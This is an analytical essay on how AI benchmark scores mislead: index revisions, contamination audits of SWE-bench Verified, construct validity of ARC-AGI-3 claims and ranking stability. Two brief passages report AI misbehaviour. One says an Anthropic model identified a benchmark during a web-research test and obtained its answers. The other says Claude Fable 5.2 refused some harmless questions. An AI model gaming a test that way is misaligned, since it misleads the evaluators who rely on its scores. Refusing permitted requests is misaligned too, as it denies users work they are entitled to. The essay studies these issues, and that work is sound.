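The scale of a combined index changes whenever the organisers replace one of its benchmarks. In April 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was a weighted average of ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 led the index by 3 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

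By September, the index had the same name but some different tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) discusses results on at least four that were not among April's ten: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench v4.0. It gives GPT-6 Astra 53 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 47. These scores can be compared fairly because both use the September index. However, the 6-point gain cannot be added to GPT-5.5's 3-point lead in April to measure progress over the summer.

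The choice of tests also affects the size of the gain. Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. An index with more weight on GDPval-AA v2 would show a smaller gain.

A new version of a test can make progress look like decline. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In September, Astra led all models on Terminal-Bench v4.0 with 59%. The score was lower because the test was different. Astra's predecessor, Sol, scored 40% on v4.0, so Astra was a clear improvement.

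### Re-scoring older models

Re-scoring the same models with the same settings measures a revision's effect directly, except for random variation between runs. The models should cover a wide range of ability, since a correction can raise a strong model's score by much more than a weak one's. For example, GPT-5 Pro's five-point gain on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 would be a poor estimate of the effect on GPT-5.5.

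Fixing an error in a benchmark does not always require a full new run. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered faults in two Tier 4 problems. In the first, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI marked the stored answers again. This saves the cost of a new run and avoids random variation, because the answers stay the same. In the second, the problem statement was wrong, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI corrected the statement and reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Two of those models solved it.

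Another check is to compare results on the items that a revision left unchanged. FrontierMath has 203 such problems. If a new model beats an old one on these, the corrections cannot be the reason.

A benchmark's version number should change when its settings change, as well as when its items do. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit for each FrontierMath problem tenfold, gave the benchmark a new version number and re-ran a selection of strong models. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5's score on Tiers 1-3 had risen from 25% to 29% in an earlier trial of the larger limit. The model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of the four-point rise may have been chance.

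Re-scoring old models is not always practical, because developers withdraw them and some need extensive changes to work with new software. For these reasons, METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It used the old estimates for these models to extend its new trend back to 2019, and marked them as such on the chart. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, almost exactly the same as before, even though progress since 2023 looked faster.

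A model may also change while its name stays the same. In the safety results for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, not the versions it first released. It warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and other details have changed.

Corrections can bias scores upward, because developers have most reason to look for faults when their own model does badly, as when OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a success that also deserved scrutiny. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved a Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. An audit should therefore check a random sample of passed items as well as failed ones.

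Evaluators should publish the old and new series side by side and mark where the version changes. Joining them without a mark can mislead even careful readers. One public ranking of Tier 4 results, built mostly from Epoch AI's version 2 data, lists GPT-5.5 Pro in eleventh place with 39.6%, just ahead of Kimi K3 with 39.0%. But GPT-5.5 Pro's score comes from version 1, where at least seven of the 48 problems were too faulty to keep.

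## Could the model have seen the answers or been trained towards the test?

Contamination has probably added several percentage points to scores on SWE-bench Verified, the older coding test whose tasks come from public software projects. Nobody has shown that contamination produced most of any headline jump. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 also appears on private items. Training on tasks that resemble a test is harder to rule out, because it can raise scores on private items too.

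### Four routes to a higher score

A model can see the answers most directly when its training data contains them exactly, for example because a developer collected a web page or software project that includes them. The training data may also contain reworded copies, such as translations or the same problem with different names. Developers usually filter out test items by searching for matching strings of words, which misses most reworded copies.

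A developer can also train a model on many tasks made to resemble the test, without using any of its items. Finally, a model with internet access may find the answer during the test.

| Route | Does a private test set block it? |
|---|---|
| Exact answers in the training data | Yes |
| Reworded copies in the training data | Yes, unless the author adapted the item from published material |
| Training on similar tasks | No |
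| Finding the answer during the test | Yes, if the answers are not online or the system runs offline |

A semi-private set gives weaker protection, because developers receive the questions, although normally not the answers.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is based on a bug that programmers fixed in an open-source Python project. As in SWE-Bench Pro, the model must change the old code so that it passes hidden tests. Because the real fixes are public, they can easily enter a model's training data.

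The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in February. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

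| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description omits | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

These were unusually hard tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of it.

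GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. Contamination could account for less than that if the model guessed some of the missing details from a project's naming habits, or for more if memory also helped it with ordinary tasks.

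OpenAI then looked for memorized material more directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

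All three models reproduced original fixes or other exact details for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a bug description and its fix when given only the task's ID number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered. It also reports that models do better on problems they have seen, without saying how much better. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming ability therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

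After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model had reproduced a complete fix.

### Why memory helps most with incomplete tasks

If a description is complete, a capable model can work out the fix, so remembering it adds little. If the tests require a name that the description omits, programming skill is of little use, but a model that remembers the real fix knows the name. The effect on the whole score is roughly:

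gain = share of items remembered × (success with memory − success without it)

Suppose a model remembers 20% of the items and solves 95% of those:

| Success on these items without memory | Gain in the total score |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 points |
| 30% | 13 points |
| 2% | 19 points |

Contamination can distort scores most on a new, difficult benchmark, because models would otherwise fail it. But for memory alone to explain the rise from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a model would have to remember the answers to about 96% of the items.

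Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much seeing the answers in training raised scores on tasks that models could not solve by skill. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible values, with no clue to the right one. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same task. Models scored about 25% without having seen the answer, as expected from guessing, and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher after seeing it in training.

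The gain was modest even though the training data repeated each answer 64 times. Singh also applied the extra training at less than full strength, so subtracting these figures from another benchmark's score would not correct it.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new version, GSM1k, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The method works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, and writing them is expensive.

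An easier method is to compare the model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. *SWE-rebench* (2025) supports this by continually collecting new programming tasks. A lower score on the later tasks is a warning sign, but those tasks may simply be harder. Question style also matters, because two sets of questions based on the same documents can show different patterns over time.

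In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) checked each task for signs that a model had seen the answer in training. They first tested whether the model could complete rare phrases from a software project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the task's fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. On models with published training data, this second check rated exposed fixes higher than unexposed ones about nine times in ten. Older methods based on the probabilities that a model assigns to text did little better than chance.

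For each model, Wu and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks it had probably seen, which left 174 or fewer of the 500. The scores of the top ten systems fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Part of this fall occurred because the remaining tasks were harder. Tasks that take a programmer at least an hour made up 9% of the full set but 15% of the 174. Adjusting for difficulty reduces the largest fall from 8.3 points to 5.3 and the smallest from 4.1 to 1.6.

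Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on tasks that take one to four hours fell by more than 20% relative to the original score. At most 25 of these tasks remained after the removal, so chance could account for much of the drop.

Removing the exposed tasks lowered the score of the best 2023 systems by 42.5% of its original value, but by 2025 the drop was only 5.2%. Scores on the remaining tasks therefore rose proportionally faster than scores on the full benchmark, and contamination cannot explain that rise.

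### Disguising the test

Another approach is to keep the task but change its appearance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the bug descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, and reordered and partly rewrote the code without changing how the programs behaved.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
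| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the descriptions alone had no effect on the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points. The models also needed many more steps to navigate the disguised code.

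These drops in score may overstate the effect of leaked answers. A model that has learned Django's code well can find the right file faster, as an experienced Django programmer can, and that ability is useful in real work. Unfamiliar names may also make any project harder to understand.

To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score was 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation only weakly, because the same proportional drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks.

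Experiments disagree about whether rewording test problems removes the advantage of having memorised them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems. Ten copies made little difference, but scores rose sharply at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

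In Singh's experiment, by contrast, the models still gained 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, probably because they had to remember only one value, whereas the models of Schaeffer and colleagues had to reproduce a whole solution. A drop in score after rewording therefore suggests memorization, but a stable score does not rule it out.

### What memory probes can miss

A memory probe, such as OpenAI's 15-turn questioning, needs a comparison with material outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Much of what looks like memory may therefore be good guessing.

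A model can also benefit from material it cannot recite, or recite a fix it could have worked out anyway. Even clear evidence of exposure is a weak guide to its effect at the time of the test, because later training can weaken that effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more training on fresh data diluted the benefit. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the benefit can fade but was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times in the training data.

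Deliberate contamination does not guarantee a high score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model's training data included six complete benchmarks, each repeated three times. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

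### Reworded copies and similar tasks

If a developer publishes its model's training data, anyone can search it for benchmark questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) and found exact copies of about half the puzzles in the logic benchmark ZebraLogic. For 78% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces, they found at least one passage that a language model judged equivalent.

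They then tested the effect of reworded copies on MuSR, a benchmark that includes 250 murder mysteries. They trained one version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples. For another, they replaced 5% of the examples with reworded versions of half the mysteries. They also tested both versions on True Detective, a different set of mysteries.

| Olmo 3 | Mysteries with reworded copies | Other MuSR mysteries | True Detective |
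|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.8% | 42.8% | 29.3% |
| After ordinary training | 50.0% | 50.0% | 28.0% |
| After training with reworded copies | 66.4% | 54.4% | 28.0% |

The first two rows give the scores for all 250 mysteries. The reworded copies raised the score by about 16 points on the mysteries they matched. The gain of about 4 points on the other mysteries is small enough to be chance, and the same experiment with the model Qwen3 showed no such gain.

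In a more extreme experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 only on copies of half the mysteries, and its score rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. Its score on True Detective hardly changed. The model had become better at MuSR-style mysteries in general, so private MuSR items would not have exposed the problem.

ARC Prize's founders suspect something similar on their own benchmarks. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles use for the digits 3 and 6, although its prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They argue that such a model can do unusually well on private puzzles that are too similar to the public ones. They could not measure the size of this effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

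Hundreds of ARC puzzles are public, so the colours do not show that private puzzles leaked. Some competitors openly train on similar tasks, and the 2025 winning team generated many artificial puzzles for this purpose.

People usually read a score on a reasoning benchmark as evidence of a wider ability, but practice on one type of puzzle can raise the score without improving that ability. Such practice still teaches the model something. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a developer could train a model on every common task, and that it might then matter little to users whether the skills transfer.

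### Two cases that developers disclosed in 2026

Soofi S is an open German and English model built by a German research consortium. Its training data included reworded questions from 25 benchmarks. The questions were supposed to come only from the parts that benchmark makers provide for training. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, has no such part, but the site that hosts it labels the whole test "train". The consortium's software relied on that label and included the test questions in the training data, according to Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

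During the later stage of training, the score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual, and scores on clean tests rose by similar amounts, so the team didn't notice that the training data contained GPQA questions. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published training data, and the consortium then withdrew its GPQA scores.

The original results had put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of a model with the same architecture on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Its lead on MMLU's science and mathematics questions was only 1.1 points. The difference might have prompted a check for contamination, but it doesn't show how much of the GPQA-Diamond lead came from contamination.

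The second case involved Grok 4.5, which the coding-software company Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, an internal test that uses tasks from real Cursor sessions, according to Epoch AI. Cursor could not determine how large the advantage was and left the score out of its results.

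Even with that code removed, CursorBench would not be a neutral test of Grok 4.5, because the model also trained on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, including records of how people used its software. Those records may resemble the test tasks even if they contain none of the answers.

### Finding the answer during the test

A model that can browse the web may find a benchmark's answers even if its training data did not contain them. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes an Anthropic model that, during a test of web research, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers.

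Evaluators can prevent a model from looking up answers online by running the test offline, or they can check the record of its searches afterwards. They also need to decide what counts as cheating. Using an old preprint, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did on a FrontierMath problem, is more like ordinary research than like copying from an answer key.

### What developers can see

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but Epoch's description of the benchmark does not give the size of that part. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on those problems, but outsiders have to trust that it did not.

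If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems the company has than on those Epoch AI held back. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison should include other developers' models. A gap that appears only in OpenAI's models would be suspicious.

The available scores suggest that the rise did not require access to the benchmark problems. Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol later solved every private Tier 4 problem, including any that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

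On ARC-AGI-2, a developer that kept the semi-private puzzles could work out the answers and train on them, although there is no evidence that any did. The competition runs entries offline on private puzzles, so leaks are less likely there. Its best score also passed 90%, so leaked puzzles are not needed to explain scores that high.

### Which patterns point to contamination?

No single comparison is decisive, but several together can make contamination much more or less likely.

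| Comparison | Points to contamination | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Old items and equally hard new ones | The score is clearly lower on the new items | The scores are similar |
| Public and private items of equal difficulty | The score rises mainly on the public items | It rises equally on both |
| Items with missing information | The model supplies arbitrary details from the original answer | The model fails these items but solves complete ones |
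| Original and reworded items | The score falls after rewording | The score stays the same, though this is weak evidence |
| Developers with and without access | Only models from developers with access improve | Models from both improve |
| The same model in two harnesses | Neither result is evidence of contamination | A gain cannot come from new training data |

The shape of a score's rise is a poor guide to contamination. A sudden gain on only one benchmark deserves investigation, but contamination can also produce a slow, ordinary-looking rise, as in the Soofi S case.

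By these criteria, contamination probably doesn't explain most of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because its tasks are public and Mythos 5 passed at least 26 to 36 unfair ones. Those passes account for about four or five points of the 57-point rise, but memory may also have helped with other tasks. Scores on equally hard tasks created after the model's training cutoff would give a better estimate.

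Training on similar tasks remains possible in all three cases, since it can raise scores on old, new, public and private items. To detect it, evaluators need a different kind of test of the same ability, as True Detective was for MuSR.

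## Does the score also rise on other tests of the same ability?

GPT-6 Astra's scores rose on some other tests as well as on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored much higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests in which a model must work out how an unfamiliar program behaves, but it gained almost nothing on some tests of coding and life science. This pattern fits the claim that Astra is better at learning in unfamiliar settings, but gives much less support to the claim that it has reached general intelligence.

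### From a set of games to a claim about learning

Judging a benchmark's construct validity means asking whether success on its tasks is good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well a system learns in a setting it has never seen. The tasks are small games on a grid. Each game introduces a few mechanics, and later levels combine them into harder puzzles, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments. The games require no language or outside knowledge, so a system that solves one has presumably learned its rules by playing.

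That inference is reasonable for other games of this kind but weaker for the real world. The games are deterministic, so a player can try an action once and rely on it having the same result whenever the same situation recurs. Each game also has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its benchmarks to find the remaining gap between AI and people. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a system that fails games ordinary people solve must lack something that people have. Passing shows only that the system has closed that particular gap. ARC Prize therefore calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not proof of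 AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Unlike Brockman's claim, Kamradt's is limited to one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3.

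### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences up to 2024. Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, 35% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

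These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of math problems, a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They note that some readers also treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, which requires a separate argument. Brockman's reading of Astra's result likewise requires more evidence than ARC Prize's does.

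### The test of agreement

If a model has improved at an ability, its scores should also rise on other sound tests of that ability, including tests that different people built from different tasks. Psychologists call agreement between such tests convergent validity. They also check discriminant validity, which is whether a test agrees less closely with tests of other abilities. Without this check, a rise on many tests might show only that the new model is better in general.

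In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure, then compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with other reasoning benchmarks. Scores on such tests may largely reflect one general ability, and the study did not separate out its effect.

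Scores on different tests can also agree because the tests share a format. In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that a language model graded. When the researchers grouped the tests only by whether a language model graded them, sharing a subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

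The most convincing evidence for a jump would therefore be a gain on tests with the same purpose but a different format, and a smaller gain on tests of other abilities. The table compares Sol with Astra. The scores come from OpenAI's announcement, except those for ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam.

| Test | What the model must do | Sol | Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Learn a game by playing it | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
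| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Turn recent software flaws into working attacks | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Do scientific work through a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out a program's logic without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's First Exam, one attempt | Answer questions that are easy for people | 87.2% | 96.8% | 1.5 |
| AutomationBench | Complete business tasks across several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
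| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Write software | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| LifeSciBench | Solve life-science problems | 59.9% | 60.3% | Under 0.1 |

SRE-Bench is probably the best match for ARC-AGI-3 in purpose. Both require the model to discover how an unknown system works, but in SRE-Bench the system is a compiled program instead of a coloured grid. Sol failed 44% of the SRE-Bench tasks and Astra failed 12%. ARC-AGI-2 looks more like ARC-AGI-3 but is a poor check, because Sol was already near the maximum score. On a set of 120 tasks, the two models would differ by only three tasks.

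OpenAI chose most of these tests and ran its own models on them. It also changed some figures after publication. TNW reports that one revision raised Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, which would reduce Astra's gain to 1.6 log-odds. Developers train heavily on security and command-line work, so gains on those tests may come from practice rather than a better ability to learn. The sizes of gains are only roughly comparable across benchmarks.

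### Why the Artificial Analysis index hardly moved at first

Outside testers saw a much smaller improvement on launch day, 3 September. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, and two points higher than Sol on the same firm's Coding Agent Index. Within a week, Astra led Sol by six points on the Intelligence Index and seven on the Coding Agent Index.

The indices had changed in the meantime. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis added two tests of professional work to the Intelligence Index and removed GPQA Diamond, the science test, because the best models had saturated it. This version put Astra four points ahead. Three days later, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and a test of banking support with AutomationBench-AA.

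Harder tests can reveal an improvement that saturated ones hide. The new version of Terminal-Bench did this. Astra beat Sol on it by 19 points, a little over two standard errors for 66 tasks. But Artificial Analysis also removed a banking support test, on which Astra had done worse than Sol in the launch-day index, according to TNW. The firm had been preparing these changes for months and had held some back to keep the index stable during recent launches. There is no sign that it made them to favour Astra.

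We can use the published weights to estimate where the six points came from. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so a 19-point gain adds about 1.9 points. Astra also gave wrong answers less often when it did not know the right one. Artificial Analysis measured a fall in this hallucination rate from 92% to 51%. If the index converts the rate directly into a score with a weight of 5%, the change adds another two points. About a third of the index gain would then have little to do with learning in unfamiliar settings.

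None of the index's 11 components is an interactive game. General tasks, such as answering factual questions and reading documents, account for 30% of the weight, science for 20% and coding for 20%. The remaining 30% goes to tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. AutomationBench-AA is the most similar to ARC-AGI-3, because the model has to discover how to operate each application, but it accounts for only 5% of the weight.

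The flat launch-day score is therefore weak evidence against ARC Prize's narrower claim, because a model could become much better at exploring unknown systems without knowing more facts or reading documents more accurately. The flat score is stronger evidence against Brockman's claim, because a leap in general intelligence should raise scores on most kinds of demanding work. Even on the revised index, Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Replacing a few benchmarks would have less effect on an index with far more of them, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that index would also measure general ability.

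A closer check on ARC-AGI-3 would test learning by doing in a very different environment. In November, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. The model practises each task in five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. The evaluators then score it on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. If models that lead on ARC-AGI-3 also improve quickly there, the case that they have a general ability to learn will be much stronger.

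### Easy questions and consistent answers

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, shows how high scores can mislead. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. A typical question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts.

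Astra also outscored Sol on this test, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. It failed about a quarter as many questions as Sol on a single attempt, and it scored 83.4% for consistent answers, compared with Sol's 54.2%. OpenAI had no part in building the test, and its format is very different from that of ARC-AGI-3. But the questions do not require a model to learn rules by acting, so the gain suggests that Astra is more reliable in general and is little evidence about learning in particular.

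The choice of questions probably affects the comparison too. Kelly and colleagues used the failures of older models, including GPT-5.5, to choose questions. Sol may share some of GPT-5.5's weaknesses, which would exaggerate Astra's gain. Because the questions were chosen to expose blind spots, the failure rates are also probably higher than they would be for everyday requests.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions in pictures, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to fix these errors. More reasoning effort raised the consistent score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol problems, but only from 67% to 70% on vision problems.

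Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the reason is rarely a lack of ability, since the best models solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is too lenient, because a family counts as solved after one correct answer in 16 attempts at four different questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was 97.8% with one attempt and only 97.9% with four. It failed about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, so it does seem to lack some ability that those questions require.

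People also made mistakes when working alone without a calculator. They answered 91% of the original questions in each family correctly, even though the researchers had already removed questions that more than one in four people got wrong. People did best on the picture questions, where models did worst, so the study shows that people and models fail in different places. It does not show that models are less reliable than people overall, because nobody measured how consistently people answer all four versions. A human-level score on a set of games is a poor guide to whether a model can do other things that people find easy.

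### Do rankings travel better than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that people should trust a benchmark's ranking of models more than its scores. The ranking often stays the same on a new dataset, while the scores can change a lot.

Much of the evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the models had not simply adapted to the old test.

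*ImageNot* (2024) describes a more demanding check. Researchers built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways, and trained the best-known model designs on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly between the two datasets.

In these experiments, all the designs learned from the same training data. Developers of language models choose their own data, so one model's data may include far more examples of a type of task than another's. This is an additional reason why the ranking of language models can change from one test to the next.

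Some evidence from language models still supports Hardt. The order of models stayed similar after FrontierMath was corrected, and Artificial Analysis reported the same after it improved its grading in August. Both were revisions of existing tests, where stable rankings are least surprising. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark based on published psychology experiments, reports that the order of leading models is more stable than how closely they match people. But its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and two models are too few to establish a stable order.

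Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from an earlier study. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.25 on four others that were sensitive to how models formatted their answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

The September revisions of the Intelligence Index offer another case. OpenAI's announcement lists the launch-day scores, and Artificial Analysis published the new ones four days later:

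| Model | Launch-day index | Index on 7 September | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | 14 |

Every score fell by at least eight points. Four of the five models kept their order relative to one another, as Hardt's argument predicts, but Astra rose from fourth to joint first. The order of closely matched models can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Sol on DeepSWE by 74% to 73%, while Artificial Analysis found that Sol won by 72% to 68% in its coding index.

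Rankings differ more between tests of different abilities than between tests of the same ability. Claude Fable 5.2 leads ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, 31 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. It scored slightly below Argon on Humanity's First Exam, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

### How much of a jump carries over

A jump is measured in absolute scores, the part of a benchmark result that carries over least to other tests. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or its 99.9% with the adapter, does not predict how often it will succeed in another unfamiliar setting. A ranking carries over better, but it doesn't show how large the jump was, because a model ranks above its predecessor whether it leads by one point or by 55.

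The size might still carry over if improvements on different tests were proportional, as they roughly were in the ImageNot experiment. Three OpenAI models from 2026 allow a small check, with gains in log-odds:

| Step | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Humanity's First Exam, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The two steps were equally large on ARC-AGI-3, but on Humanity's First Exam the second was about seven times as large as the first. The size of the first step on ARC-AGI-3 is very uncertain, because GPT-5.5's score was only 0.4% and came from very different instructions. Even so, the three models rank in the same order on both tests, though the tests differ in when most of the improvement happened.

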